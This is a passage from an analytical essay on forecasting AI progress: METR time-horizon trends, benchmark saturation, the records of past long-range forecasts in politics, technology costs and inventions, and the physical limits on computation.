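where p is the probability that the system completes a task that takes a person time t. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50 per cent horizon. β measures how quickly success becomes less likely as tasks get longer. If β is 0.6, for example, the system has an 80 per cent chance of success only on tasks about a tenth as long as h.

The horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, although people often take it to mean how long an AI system can work without supervision. The system usually finishes the tasks much faster than a person would.

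Kwa and colleagues introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) and found that the 50 per cent horizon of the leading systems had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR (2026) later enlarged the set of tasks and recalculated the doubling time as 196 days for models released since 2019, 131 days for those since 2023 and 89 days for those since 2024.

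In February 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, whose time horizon METR estimated at about 12 hours. The table extends each trend from there for three years, counting 2,000 hours as a year of work.

| Models in the trend | Doubling time | Doublings in three years | Horizon in February 2029 | In human working time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 12.3 | 60,000 hours | 30 years |
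| Since 2023 | 131 days | 8.4 | 4,000 hours | 2 years |
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 5.6 | 570 hours | 3 to 4 months |

The highest result is about a hundred times the lowest, although all three use the same measure and start from the same model. The fitting period since 2024 reflects current methods but contains few models, while the one since 2019 contains more but includes systems very unlike today's. Even for the middle period, METR's confidence interval for the doubling time runs from 107 to 161 days. Over three years, that range alone gives results from about 1,300 to 14,000 hours.

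The starting point is uncertain too. When METR left out publicly available tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Starting from the lower figure reduces every projection by 40 per cent. On the fastest trend, this delays any given horizon by only about two months, so the projections depend far more on the doubling time.

The formula can also give odd results. When METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were better than the real ones. The real failures on a few easy tasks had flattened the fitted curve, so it reached 50 per cent at a longer task length.

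Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty for AI rises evenly with the time a task takes humans. He found that tasks that take humans about 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take about 2 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. METR puts GPT-4's horizon at under 4 minutes, and the leading models after it passed through this easier range. Part of the rapid growth in horizons since 2023 may therefore result from using human working time as the scale.

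Even an accurate projection would apply mainly to software. A main contributor to the horizon research, writing for METR (2026), reports that horizons are similar for mathematics but 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require looking at a computer screen. If the horizons for these screen-based tasks also double every 131 days, they are roughly two years behind those for software.

### Tests with a ceiling

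When METR enlarged its task set in January 2026, it acknowledged that the new set still had relatively few tasks the latest systems could not do. It now warns that any horizon above 16 hours is unreliable. None of its roughly 230 tasks takes a person more than 30 hours, and METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more. For the others it relied on estimates, which are often wrong by a factor of two or more. The projections in the table therefore start almost at the limit of what METR can measure and extend far beyond it.

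Mathematicians wrote the problems in FrontierMath Tier 4, a mathematics test for AI systems, to be at the level of research. When the test came out in July 2025, the best system solved about 5 per cent of them. In September 2026, according to the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent, and Epoch AI, the research group that runs the test, declared it saturated. The two scores are not strictly comparable, because Epoch had corrected the problems and reduced their number from 50 to 43, but those changes can't explain such a large increase.

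Once several systems score nearly 100 per cent on a test, it can't show whether one is slightly better than another or a thousand times better. Harder problems help only while people can still write them and check the answers. METR's time horizon also has a practical limit, because timing one person on a 60,000-hour task would take thirty years of full-time work.

Some measures can track AI progress beyond human ability. Chess programs are rated by playing one another, so their ratings can keep rising long after no human can beat them. A mathematician can give an AI a problem that nobody has solved and have a computer check any proof it produces. These methods show that one system is better than another or that it solved a particular problem, but not what else it could do. Much valuable work can't be tested in either way.

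METR responded in November 2026 by adding longer and more open-ended tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that the abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of the new tasks. In one, AI systems designed tests for other AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. In the other, AI systems scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. AI systems therefore still have plenty of room to improve on these tasks, but the scores depend on the judgement of METR's staff, who might not recognise a better design than their own.

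### How recent forecasts have done

At the end of 2024, a survey collected forecasts from 421 people about AI progress in the coming year. Most expected rapid progress, and half thought that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Epoch AI later compared the median forecasts with the results.

| Question | Latest value before the forecast | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
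|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 is the human baseline) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (all levels except Tier 4) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
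| Americans who name technology as the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The forecasts of test scores were good, with errors in both directions, but the forecasts of effects were much worse. Revenue was almost double the forecast, partly because the survey gave an outdated starting figure, and public concern was less than a third of the forecast level. People who expected such machines by 2030 predicted the scores about as well as people who expected them later, so a year of accurate score forecasts did little to show which group was right about the longer term.

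*AI 2027*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, is much more detailed. It depicts AI systems taking over all coding early in 2027 and becoming superintelligent by the end of that year. Not all of its authors thought this timing was the most likely. Eli Lifland, one of them, says in the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026) that it was close to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast when they began writing. He adds that a detailed story is less likely to come true than a vague one, but gives people something specific to examine.

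The AI Futures Project graded its own predictions for 2025 and found that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. The best score on SWE-bench Verified in mid-2025 was 74.5 per cent, compared with a prediction of 85. OpenAI was worth $500 billion in October, four months later than predicted, but its annualised revenue of about $20 billion slightly exceeded the predicted $18 billion. The group got 65 per cent by averaging over categories, whereas averaging over individual predictions gives 75 per cent, with a median of 84.

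If progress continued at 65 per cent of the pace in the scenario, the progress it places in the 21 months between publication and January 2027 would take 32 months. The takeoff would then run from the end of 2027 to mid-2029. The group expected growth in computing power and staff to slow down, so it moved these dates to mid-2028 and mid-2030. The takeoff would last eighteen months on the first estimate and two years on the second, compared with about one year in the scenario. Both estimates assume that the pace measured in 2025 is a guide to the pace during a takeoff, which nobody has yet been able to test.

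The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of AI experts and superforecasters, who have outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports a survey from late 2025 about LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert predicted that the best AI score would be 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 per cent soon after the survey closed, five years earlier than predicted.

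A reader commenting on the article points out that the test had only 15 problems. Four earlier models had each solved one, and between them they had solved three different problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, so it added less to what AI systems could collectively do than the jump in the top score suggests, though the forecast was still far too low.

The panel did a little better in the spring of 2026, when it forecast the longest 80 per cent horizon any system would reach by the end of the year. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports medians of 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 for superforecasters. Before the survey closed, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos to its chart at 3 hours 6 minutes.

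The same panel expects artificial general intelligence (AGI) to be a long way off. The median expert gave an 80 per cent probability that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and a median date of 2050 if that happens. Superforecasters gave a median date of 2047. The definition is demanding, since the system must outperform a top professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. Because the 2050 date is conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, the overall chance of AGI by 2050 is only 40 per cent, which is half of 80 per cent.

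Other forecasts have been far too early. *2025 in AI predictions* includes Elon Musk's claim that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025, and a programmer's offer to bet up to $100,000 that his own project would have AGI by the end of that year. It rates Musk's prediction mostly false and the programmer's false. Confident public predictions don't fairly represent what informed people believed, but these show that people have sometimes overestimated AI progress, not only underestimated it.

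On Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts, the median date for the first general AI system was about 2031 at the end of 2024. By July 2026 it was October 2032, even though AI test scores had risen enormously in between. A median date tends to move later simply because time passes without the event. Suppose someone thinks AGI is equally likely to arrive in each of the ten years from 2025 to 2034, so her median is the end of 2029. If 2025 and 2026 pass without it and she changes nothing else, her median becomes the end of 2030. Forecasters may also have decided that high test scores mean less than they had thought.

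The AI Futures Project also moved its dates later during 2025, before returning to 2027 in its update of November 2026.

### When AI systems take over the research

Human researchers produced the progress behind all these trends, with growing help from machines. During a takeoff, AI systems would do most of that work. Someone who extends the trends through a takeoff assumes that the pace stays the same when the researchers become faster, more numerous and perhaps more capable. The trends provide no evidence for this, because they include no period in which AI systems did most of the research.

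The opposing view is that the trends have already survived large changes in how people develop AI. Since 2019, developers have gone from building bigger models to using reinforcement learning, giving systems more time to reason and having AI write much of the code. When Kwa and colleagues compared several curves with the horizons of models released up to March 2025, an exponential fitted much better than a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a definite date. Similarly, engineers have relied on software to design computer chips for decades, and that software ran on ever faster chips, yet Moore's law did not accelerate.

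This is good evidence that AI assistance need not produce a visible break. It is weaker evidence about full automation, because people still did part of the work in all these cases, and their part could have slowed the rest. The task horizon has also grown faster since 2024, although nobody knows how much of that is due to AI.

Between August and October 2026, METR investigated whether AI was speeding up AI development at Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on internal data, including results for unreleased models. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR concluded that the company's scores on a combined index of tests had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in computing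 power was not the cause, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI.

The estimate is fragile. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR itself warned that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later acceleration look larger than it was. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check the conclusion properly.

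People looking only at released models could reasonably have missed any acceleration. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that those models alone could fit a single sudden jump with the rate of progress otherwise unchanged, but he thinks the unreleased models rule this out. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam draws nearly the opposite conclusion from data on how OpenAI's staff use AI. He finds that the 80 per cent horizon on their real work grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. Both could be right, since Anthropic's index consists of tasks that are easy to check and Naam's data come from messier work at a different company.

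If AI research did speed up, long-range projections would change greatly. Suppose the task horizon began doubling about every 65 days in February 2026, instead of every 131. The middle projection for February 2029 would rise from 4,000 hours to about 1.3 million, or roughly sixteen human careers of work. No single person could complete such a task, so METR would have to redefine its measure before anyone could check the forecast.

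## How accurate long-range forecasts have been

Most forecasts of AI test scores can be checked within a year or two. To learn how accurate forecasts are over decades, researchers have to use older ones, which are mostly about politics and technology in general. EA Forum's *Long-range forecasting* notes that some people call a forecast long-range if it looks at least ten years ahead, though there is no settled definition. Only a handful of careful studies cover forecasts that long, and each is on a narrow subject.

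### Political experts over 25 years

From the 1980s until 2003, the psychologist Philip Tetlock ran the best-known study of expert forecasting, which he described in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). He asked 284 people who analysed politics and economics for a living to give probabilities for future events, and collected about 82,000 forecasts, most of which came due within five years. Experts struggled to do better in their own fields than people from other fields. They also struggled to beat a simple rule that assumed leaders, policies and economic indicators would keep changing as often as they had in the past.

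In Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment*, accuracy fell as experts forecast further ahead, but the book had no data on forecasts beyond five years. People often cite it as proof that experts forecast no better than chimpanzees throwing darts, or that nobody can see more than a few years ahead. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues reject both readings in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023).

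Tetlock had also asked small groups some longer-range questions, and by 2022 he and his colleagues could score the answers. He questioned 13 people in 1988, four of them experts on nuclear proliferation, and 34 in 1997, including 11 experts on proliferation and nine on borders and secession. Both groups gave the probability that each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, would declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group did the same for 40 possible border changes and secessions. Tetlock chose these subjects because they change slowly, which gave the forecasters a reasonable chance of being right.

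The researchers scored each forecast by squaring the difference between the probability and the outcome, which counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. This measure is called the Brier score, and lower is better. A forecaster who gives an event a 90 per cent chance scores 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, while one who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25.

The table compares the forecasters with two simple rules. One assigns every change a probability of zero. The other assigns every candidate a probability equal to the frequency of change later observed, which nobody could have known at the time.

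| Subject | Years ahead | "No change" rule | Correct-frequency rule | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear status | 5 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear status | 10 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear status | 25 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders and secession | 5 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders and secession | 10 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders and secession | 25 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

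Over five years, the proliferation experts did no better than someone who expected no change, because almost nothing changed. Over 25 years, they did much better than either rule. On average, they gave a 72 per cent chance to the countries that became declared nuclear powers and 9 per cent to the rest, compared with 52 and 13 per cent from the non-experts. On borders, everyone beat the rules, but only narrowly over 25 years, and the experts did no better than anyone else. One explanation Tetlock and colleagues suggest is that building a bomb depends on well-understood engineering, whereas political scientists have no equally reliable principles for predicting when a border will move.

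This evidence is encouraging, but there is very little of it. Only three countries on the list became declared nuclear powers: India and Pakistan in 1998 and North Korea in 2006. The statistical tests treat 126 combinations of country and period as separate cases, although a single nuclear test could determine the outcome of several. The forecasters spent about a minute on each country. The researchers say that they asked easy questions in a calm period.

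The forecasters also tended to raise their probabilities too little as the period grew longer. If an event has a 10 per cent chance of happening in each five-year period, the chance that it happens at least once in 25 years is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 per cent. Most forecasters who gave a five-year probability of 10 per cent or higher gave long-range probabilities lower than this calculation implies.

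Tetlock and colleagues estimated accuracy over longer periods by fitting a curve to the growth in error and extending it. On that curve, forecasts about borders become no better than always saying 50 per cent after just over 50 years, while the proliferation experts' forecasts are still comfortably better after 100. But always saying 50 per cent is a poor strategy for rare events. The "no change" rule, which requires no knowledge, has an error score of 0.12 over 25 years, about half that of always saying 50 per cent.

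The 1997 group also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat by 2022. Proliferation experts gave an average of 11 per cent and the others 18 per cent, so the experts scored better when no attack came. If an attack had come between 2007 and 2022, the experts would have scored worse, at 0.40 against 0.37. A good record on ordinary events is therefore weak evidence about who is right on an unprecedented catastrophe.

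### Technology costs

Technology offers much more data than geopolitics, because people have recorded the prices of many products for decades. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, gathered costs for 66 technologies, from transistors to Japanese beer, and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. They assumed that each cost follows a random walk with drift:

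y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

Here y(t) is the natural logarithm of the cost in year t. The drift μ is the average yearly change, which is negative for a technology that gets cheaper. The shock n(t) is random, and its typical size is K. To forecast the cost τ years ahead, the forecaster works out μ from the last m yearly changes and extends the trend. If the shocks are independent, the average squared error of the forecast is

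K²·(τ + τ²/m)

with a small correction because the forecaster has to estimate K as well.

The first term, τ, comes from the shocks, which don't reliably cancel out, so the cost tends to drift further from the trend over time. The second term, τ²/m, comes from misjudging the trend. If a forecaster thinks costs fall by 10 per cent a year when the true figure is 8, her error grows with each year she forecasts ahead. At short range the first term dominates, so forecasting four times as far ahead roughly doubles the typical error. Once the forecast extends further ahead than the data go back, the second term is larger, and the typical error grows almost in proportion to the range.

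To test this, Farmer and Lafond made 6,391 forecasts as if from many past dates, using only six years of data each time, and compared them with what happened up to 20 years later. The errors grew with range much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted, because a year of unusually fast or slow progress tends to be followed by another. They added a parameter to account for this and chose its value to match the observed errors. At the longer ranges, costs fell slightly less than forecast, though there were fewer cases.

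Farmer and Lafond use solar panels as their worked example. In 2013 a solar module cost $0.82 per watt of capacity. Over the previous 33 years the drift was −0.10, or roughly a 10 per cent fall each year, and K was 0.15. Putting these values into the full formula gives the forecasts below. The last row goes far beyond the 20 years they tested, so it shows only what the formula implies.

| Year | Years ahead | Median forecast per watt | 95% interval | Top of interval divided by bottom |
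|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 5 | $0.50 | $0.20 to $1.25 | 6 |
| 2023 | 10 | $0.30 | $0.07 to $1.26 | 17 |
| 2030 | 17 | $0.15 | $0.02 to $1.13 | 57 |
| 2063 | 50 | $0.006 | $0.00006 to $0.50 | about 8,000 |

By late 2023, modules were selling on the world market for under 20 cents a watt, below the median forecast but well inside the interval. The forecast for 2030 leaves about a 5 per cent chance that modules will cost more than they did in 2013. An energy planner can still use it, because it gives a large fall in price a high probability and states that probability. The 50-year forecast is nearly useless for planning, since its range runs from slightly cheaper modules to almost free ones.

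The test does not fully expose a weakness in the method, because Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 technologies, including nuclear power, after looking at the whole record and finding no clear fall in cost. A forecaster working partway through that period would not have known which ones to leave out. For several decades, forecasts of the cost of nuclear power in the United States were too low by a factor of about three.

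Another common method, Wright's law, ties the fall in cost to the total quantity produced instead of to time. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress* (2017) found that when one method errs, the other usually errs in the same direction and by a similar amount, so agreement between them is little evidence that either is right.

### Lists of predicted inventions

Predicting new inventions is harder than forecasting costs, because a cost forecast assumes that the technology already exists. The most thorough grading of invention predictions covers a list published in 1967. In *The Year 2000*, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American research organisation, named 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century.

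In *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002), Albright asked eight technologists and futurists to grade the list. According to Muehlhauser's *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (2016), each judge rated every item on a five-point scale from "Bingo" to "What?" (as in "What were they thinking?"). An item counted as accurate if its average rating was "Okay", the second-best grade, or better. About 45 per cent of the items passed. The judges gave their best ratings to cheap worldwide communication, business use of computers, satellite broadcasts to homes and the many uses of lasers, and their worst to human hibernation, mining with nuclear explosives and cheap ground-based missile defence.

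The judges rated about 80 per cent of the forecasts in computers and communication correct, but 50 per cent or less of those in the other eight fields, which included health, materials, transport, aerospace and defence. Albright asks whether Moore's law made computing unusually predictable. It may have, since a steady fall in the cost of computation makes it easier to guess which uses will become affordable. The economist John Kay (1998), in *The future is not what it used to be*, argued that anyone who projected the pace of the mid-1960s forward would have expected far too much change in materials, transport, drugs and lifestyles, and too little in only one large area, electronics.

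Kahn and Wiener said they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of the estimates on their list. If they meant that this share of the innovations would arrive by 2000, they were grossly overconfident. Muehlhauser thinks they probably meant this, because they gave roughly even odds, give or take a factor of five, to a separate list of 25 "less likely" innovations, and so must have considered those on the main list more likely.

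Earlier American forecasts were no more accurate. Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, found that fewer than half of the predictions from that period had come true or were on their way to doing so. Technical expertise made little or no difference to accuracy. Predictions about a technology's effects were less accurate than predictions about the technology itself, as was also true in the survey of AI forecasts for 2025.

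The inventor Ray Kurzweil's record is harder to assess because he has graded it himself. In 2010 he counted 147 predictions for 2009 in his book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and rated 127 of them, or 86 per cent, as entirely or essentially correct. Volunteers recruited by Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, then judged fewer than half of the predictions true. A later group of volunteers judged more than half of Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 plainly false. Much of the gap between his ratings and the volunteers' probably comes from how strictly people read the wording. For example, if a device predicted to be in common use by a certain date is sold in only a few shops by then, a lenient judge can call the prediction essentially correct and a strict one can call it false.

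Armstrong and his colleague Kaj Sotala also collected predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, in *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012). Of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, 95 gave a usable date. More than a third of those put the arrival 15 to 25 years after the prediction. Experts' predictions looked much like non-experts', and recent predictions looked much like older ones that had already failed. This is a good reason to distrust a date given without supporting reasons, even by an expert, but it isn't evidence that human-level AI is far off. A method that always gives "in about twenty years" would give the same answer a year before human-level AI arrived.

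### The dispute over the record

Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, examined old forecasts of this kind and concluded that little could be learned from them. Many are too vague to score. Even when a forecast is precise, the information needed to check it may be missing, for example because a government agency stopped measuring the quantity. Few forecasters gave probabilities, and it is often unclear whether they had much incentive to be accurate. In most cases there is also nothing to compare the forecasts with, so nobody can tell whether the questions were hard. Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation that employed Muehlhauser, commissioned a new study of long-range forecasts, but its results were hard to learn from for some of the same reasons.

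The missing probabilities matter because hits and misses alone don't show how good a set of forecasts was. If 45 of 100 listed inventions arrive, someone who gave each a 45 per cent chance forecast far better than someone who called all 100 nearly certain, even though both have the same number of hits.

Holden Karnofsky, who then helped to run Open Philanthropy, judged futurists more favorably in *The track record of futurists seems … fine* (2022). He had researchers collect and grade old predictions by the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Asimov did best and Heinlein worst. Karnofsky concluded that the record was mixed but respectable, and that it gave no grounds for dismissing serious attempts to think about the distant future.

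Dan Luu, a software engineer, judged the evidence much more harshly in *Futurist prediction methods and accuracy* (2022). He graded well-known futurists himself and gave most of them very low scores, including 7 per cent for Kurzweil. He thought the graders Karnofsky relied on were too generous to Asimov. According to Luu, the few people who predicted well mostly knew their subject in detail, while the famous futurists tended to apply one big idea to everything.

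Kurzweil rated his own predictions 86 per cent accurate, while Armstrong's volunteers gave him less than 50 per cent and Luu gave him 7 per cent. The graders did not all use the same set of predictions, but a spread this wide supports Muehlhauser's view. The score depends on the grader at least as much as on the forecaster. Karnofsky is right that the record doesn't show long-range thinking to be worthless, but it doesn't show that anyone can do it reliably either. Tetlock's nuclear questions and Farmer and Lafond's cost data are much better evidence, because the forecasts are numerical and the researchers compared them with a benchmark. Both concern gradual change in a world run by humans, and neither covers more than a few decades. *Prediction in international relations is hard sometimes*, a commentary on Tetlock's study, describes even the study's 25-year forecasts as medium-term.

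### If change speeds up tenfold

Suppose that AI makes the world change ten times as fast as it used to. One year would then bring as much change as ten years did before, so a forecaster whose predictions used to be usable ten years ahead could now predict only one year ahead. In general, if change speeds up by a factor of s, a usable range of R years shrinks to R/s.

For example, if solar panel costs had started to change ten times as fast in 2013, a forecast for 2018 would have covered 50 years of change at the old pace. The top of its 95 per cent interval would have been about 8,000 times the bottom, instead of six times.

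Even if faster change cut the range of reliable forecasts by a factor of a thousand, some range would remain. The argument therefore supports a gradual loss of foresight as change accelerates, which is a much weaker claim than the event horizon thesis. It also depends on several assumptions.

The assumption that forecast error depends on how much changes, rather than how much time passes, is plausible for technology costs, but some processes depend mainly on elapsed time. Nearly everyone who will be thirty in ten years is already twenty, however fast computers improve. A forecast of their number would stay reliable over most of its usual range unless faster technological change altered how many people die or migrate.

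The argument also depends on everything relevant speeding up by the same factor. Software may improve far faster than people can build factories or finish drug trials. If so, forecasts about software would lose most of their range, while forecasts about buildings might lose little. If international politics ran ten times faster, Tetlock's nuclear experts would see only two and a half years ahead instead of 25, but politics might not speed up that much as long as human governments made the decisions.

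To apply the rule, a forecaster has to know when the acceleration will start and how large it will be. A 20-year forecast that looks safe today would have to cover 110 years of change at the current pace if a tenfold acceleration began halfway through. Nobody knows whether the returns to AI research are high enough to cause a takeoff, so a forecaster can't tell how much change a forecast for 2046 has to cover.

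Another assumption is that faster progress is no more erratic than slower progress, once the forecaster allows for its speed. If progress simply ran ten times faster, each year would contain ten old years' worth of shocks, and the typical yearly shock would be √10, or about 3.2, times as large. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies with faster-falling costs also have much larger shocks. On the two lines they fitted to their data, shocks are five to eight times as large at a drift of −1.0 as at −0.1. If the same held for a single technology as it accelerated, and counting only the accumulated shocks, a forecasting range of ten years would shrink to between two and four months instead of a year. This is speculative, because the data compare different technologies, none of which improved quite that fast.

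Forecasters might also improve. If the world changed ten times as fast, they would see ten years' worth of results every year and could correct a mistaken trend sooner, perhaps with help from AI systems. But the whole measured record of forecasts comes from a period when people made the discoveries and the political decisions. If machines made them in ways people had never seen, the error per unit of change could be larger or smaller than in the past, and forecasters would have no earlier forecasts from which to estimate it.

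## What physics and computation rule out

Claims about what no technology can do don't depend on how well people have forecast in the past. Michael Nielsen argued in 1998 that people can learn a great deal about the limits of future technologies without knowing what those technologies will be. For example, anyone who accepts the conservation of energy can reject any present or future design for a perpetual motion machine, however clever its designer.

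Nielsen took two of his examples from modern physics. According to special relativity, anyone who could send signals faster than light could also send them into the past. There is no evidence that signals can be sent into the past and good theoretical reasons to doubt it, so faster-than-light communication is very probably impossible too. In 1982 two groups of researchers showed that no device can copy an unknown quantum state. They used only elementary facts known since the 1920s, so this limit on every future machine had gone unnoticed for about fifty years.

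He was answering people who assume that advanced machines will do anything the laws of physics allow, and who conclude that trying to predict what they will do is pointless. Even if the assumption is right, someone still has to work out what the laws allow, and physicists are far from finished.

### Exploratory engineering

K. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, uses what he calls exploratory engineering to work out what known physical law permits, without predicting what anyone will build. His book *Radical Abundance*, as quoted on Goodreads, gives three rules for this: explore kinds of systems that current tools can't build, ask only questions that current science can answer, and think like an engineer. An engineer whose calculation might be wrong by 10 per cent, for reasons nobody understands, can add a 50 per cent safety margin.

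*Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler* (Futurismic, 2009) quotes a passage in which Drexler applies the method to rockets, whose physics people understood long before they could build large ones. The method gives a lower bound on what technology could eventually do, because one workable design is enough to show that a machine could do something, and somebody may later find a better design. Showing that no machine could do it requires a physical law that covers every possible machine.

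Drexler's model case is the work of Konstantin Tsiolkovsky in Russia. According to Fourmilab's review of the book, Tsiolkovsky had shown by 1903 that a multistage rocket burning liquid hydrogen and oxygen could reach orbit, although he had no idea how to build the engines or the guidance system. A rocket's gain in speed equals the speed of its exhaust multiplied by the natural logarithm of its starting mass divided by its final mass. If the exhaust leaves at 4.4 kilometres a second and reaching orbit takes about 9.4, the rocket must start out e^(9.4/4.4), or about 8.5, times as heavy as it ends up. Nearly nine-tenths of its starting mass has to be fuel and oxygen, which is difficult but breaks no law of physics. Tsiolkovsky could not have predicted from this calculation that the first satellite would go up 54 years later, on a rocket that burned kerosene instead of hydrogen.

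Robin Hanson makes this criticism of Drexler's forecasts in *My Critique Of Drexler*, on Overcoming Bias. He accepts that physical law allows factories that build products with atomic precision, at costs not far above the cost of energy and raw materials. But he finds no argument for Drexler's suggestion that such factories might arrive suddenly. The same physics is compatible with steady progress for a few more centuries, or with much slower progress for millennia. Hanson guessed that engineers had come 10 to 30 per cent of the way in 27 years and had one to three centuries to go. A reader replied that this estimate assumes human minds do the work. Hanson also rejects Drexler's expectation that people would feel they had enough once such factories made them rich, since most economists have given up that idea.

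Between 2001 and 2003, the chemist Richard Smalley argued on physical grounds that molecular assemblers, Drexler's proposed machines for positioning individual atoms, could never work. A design on paper can settle such a dispute only if critics agree that it leaves nothing out, and they are more likely to agree on this for a rocket than for a machine whose parts are single molecules.

### Energy, speed and memory

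Computers offer some of the clearest examples of upper bounds. To erase a bit, a computer resets it to 0 whether it held a 0 or a 1, so two different starting states lead to the same result. At the level of atoms, physical laws never merge two states into one. The lost information therefore has to go somewhere, and it usually ends up in the random motion of nearby molecules, as heat. Rolf Landauer of IBM worked out the minimum energy this costs:

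E = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature of the surroundings in kelvin. At room temperature, about 300 K, erasing one bit takes at least 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

The Sun radiates about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts. A civilisation that captured all of it and used it to erase bits at room temperature could therefore erase at most about 1.3 × 10⁴⁷ bits a second.

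For comparison, suppose that a large data centre of 2026 draws one gigawatt and that its chips perform 10¹² arithmetic operations per joule. These round figures give a reasonable total of 10²¹ operations a second. One operation takes far more energy than one erasure, because a circuit that multiplies two numbers processes many bits. If each operation erases 1,000 bits, the Sun's output could power about 10⁴⁴ operations a second, 10²³ times as many as the data centre performs.

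Most of that gap exists because the Sun produces nearly 4 × 10¹⁷ times as much power as the data centre uses. The rest, a factor of about 350,000, or about 18 doublings, is the most engineers could gain by making such chips more efficient. If efficiency doubled every two and a half years, these chips would reach Landauer's limit in about 46 years, though they could reach it much sooner in a fast takeoff. Engineers would then have to find more power or change how the chips compute.

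Energy also limits how fast a computer can run. Under the Margolus–Levitin bound, a result in quantum mechanics, a system with average energy E needs at least πħ/2E seconds to change into a clearly different state, where ħ is Planck's reduced constant. Every operation requires such a change, so a computer can perform at most 2E/πħ operations a second. *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (Lloyd, 2000) applies the bound to a one-kilogram computer that uses its entire mass as energy. By E = mc², that is 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, which allows about 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. Splitting the work among more processors doesn't raise this total, because each one gets less energy and runs more slowly.

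Lloyd did not expect anyone to build this computer. At full memory, its contents would resemble a thermonuclear explosion, at more than half a billion degrees. It could remove errors fast enough only if fewer than one operation in ten billion went wrong. Even then, according to Lloyd, the one-litre computer would need 4 × 10²⁶ watts, slightly more than the Sun's entire output. His lower estimate, for a kilogram of ordinary matter, is about 10⁴⁰ operations a second. It assumes that each atomic nucleus stores one bit and that the bits change as fast as ordinary electromagnetic forces allow.

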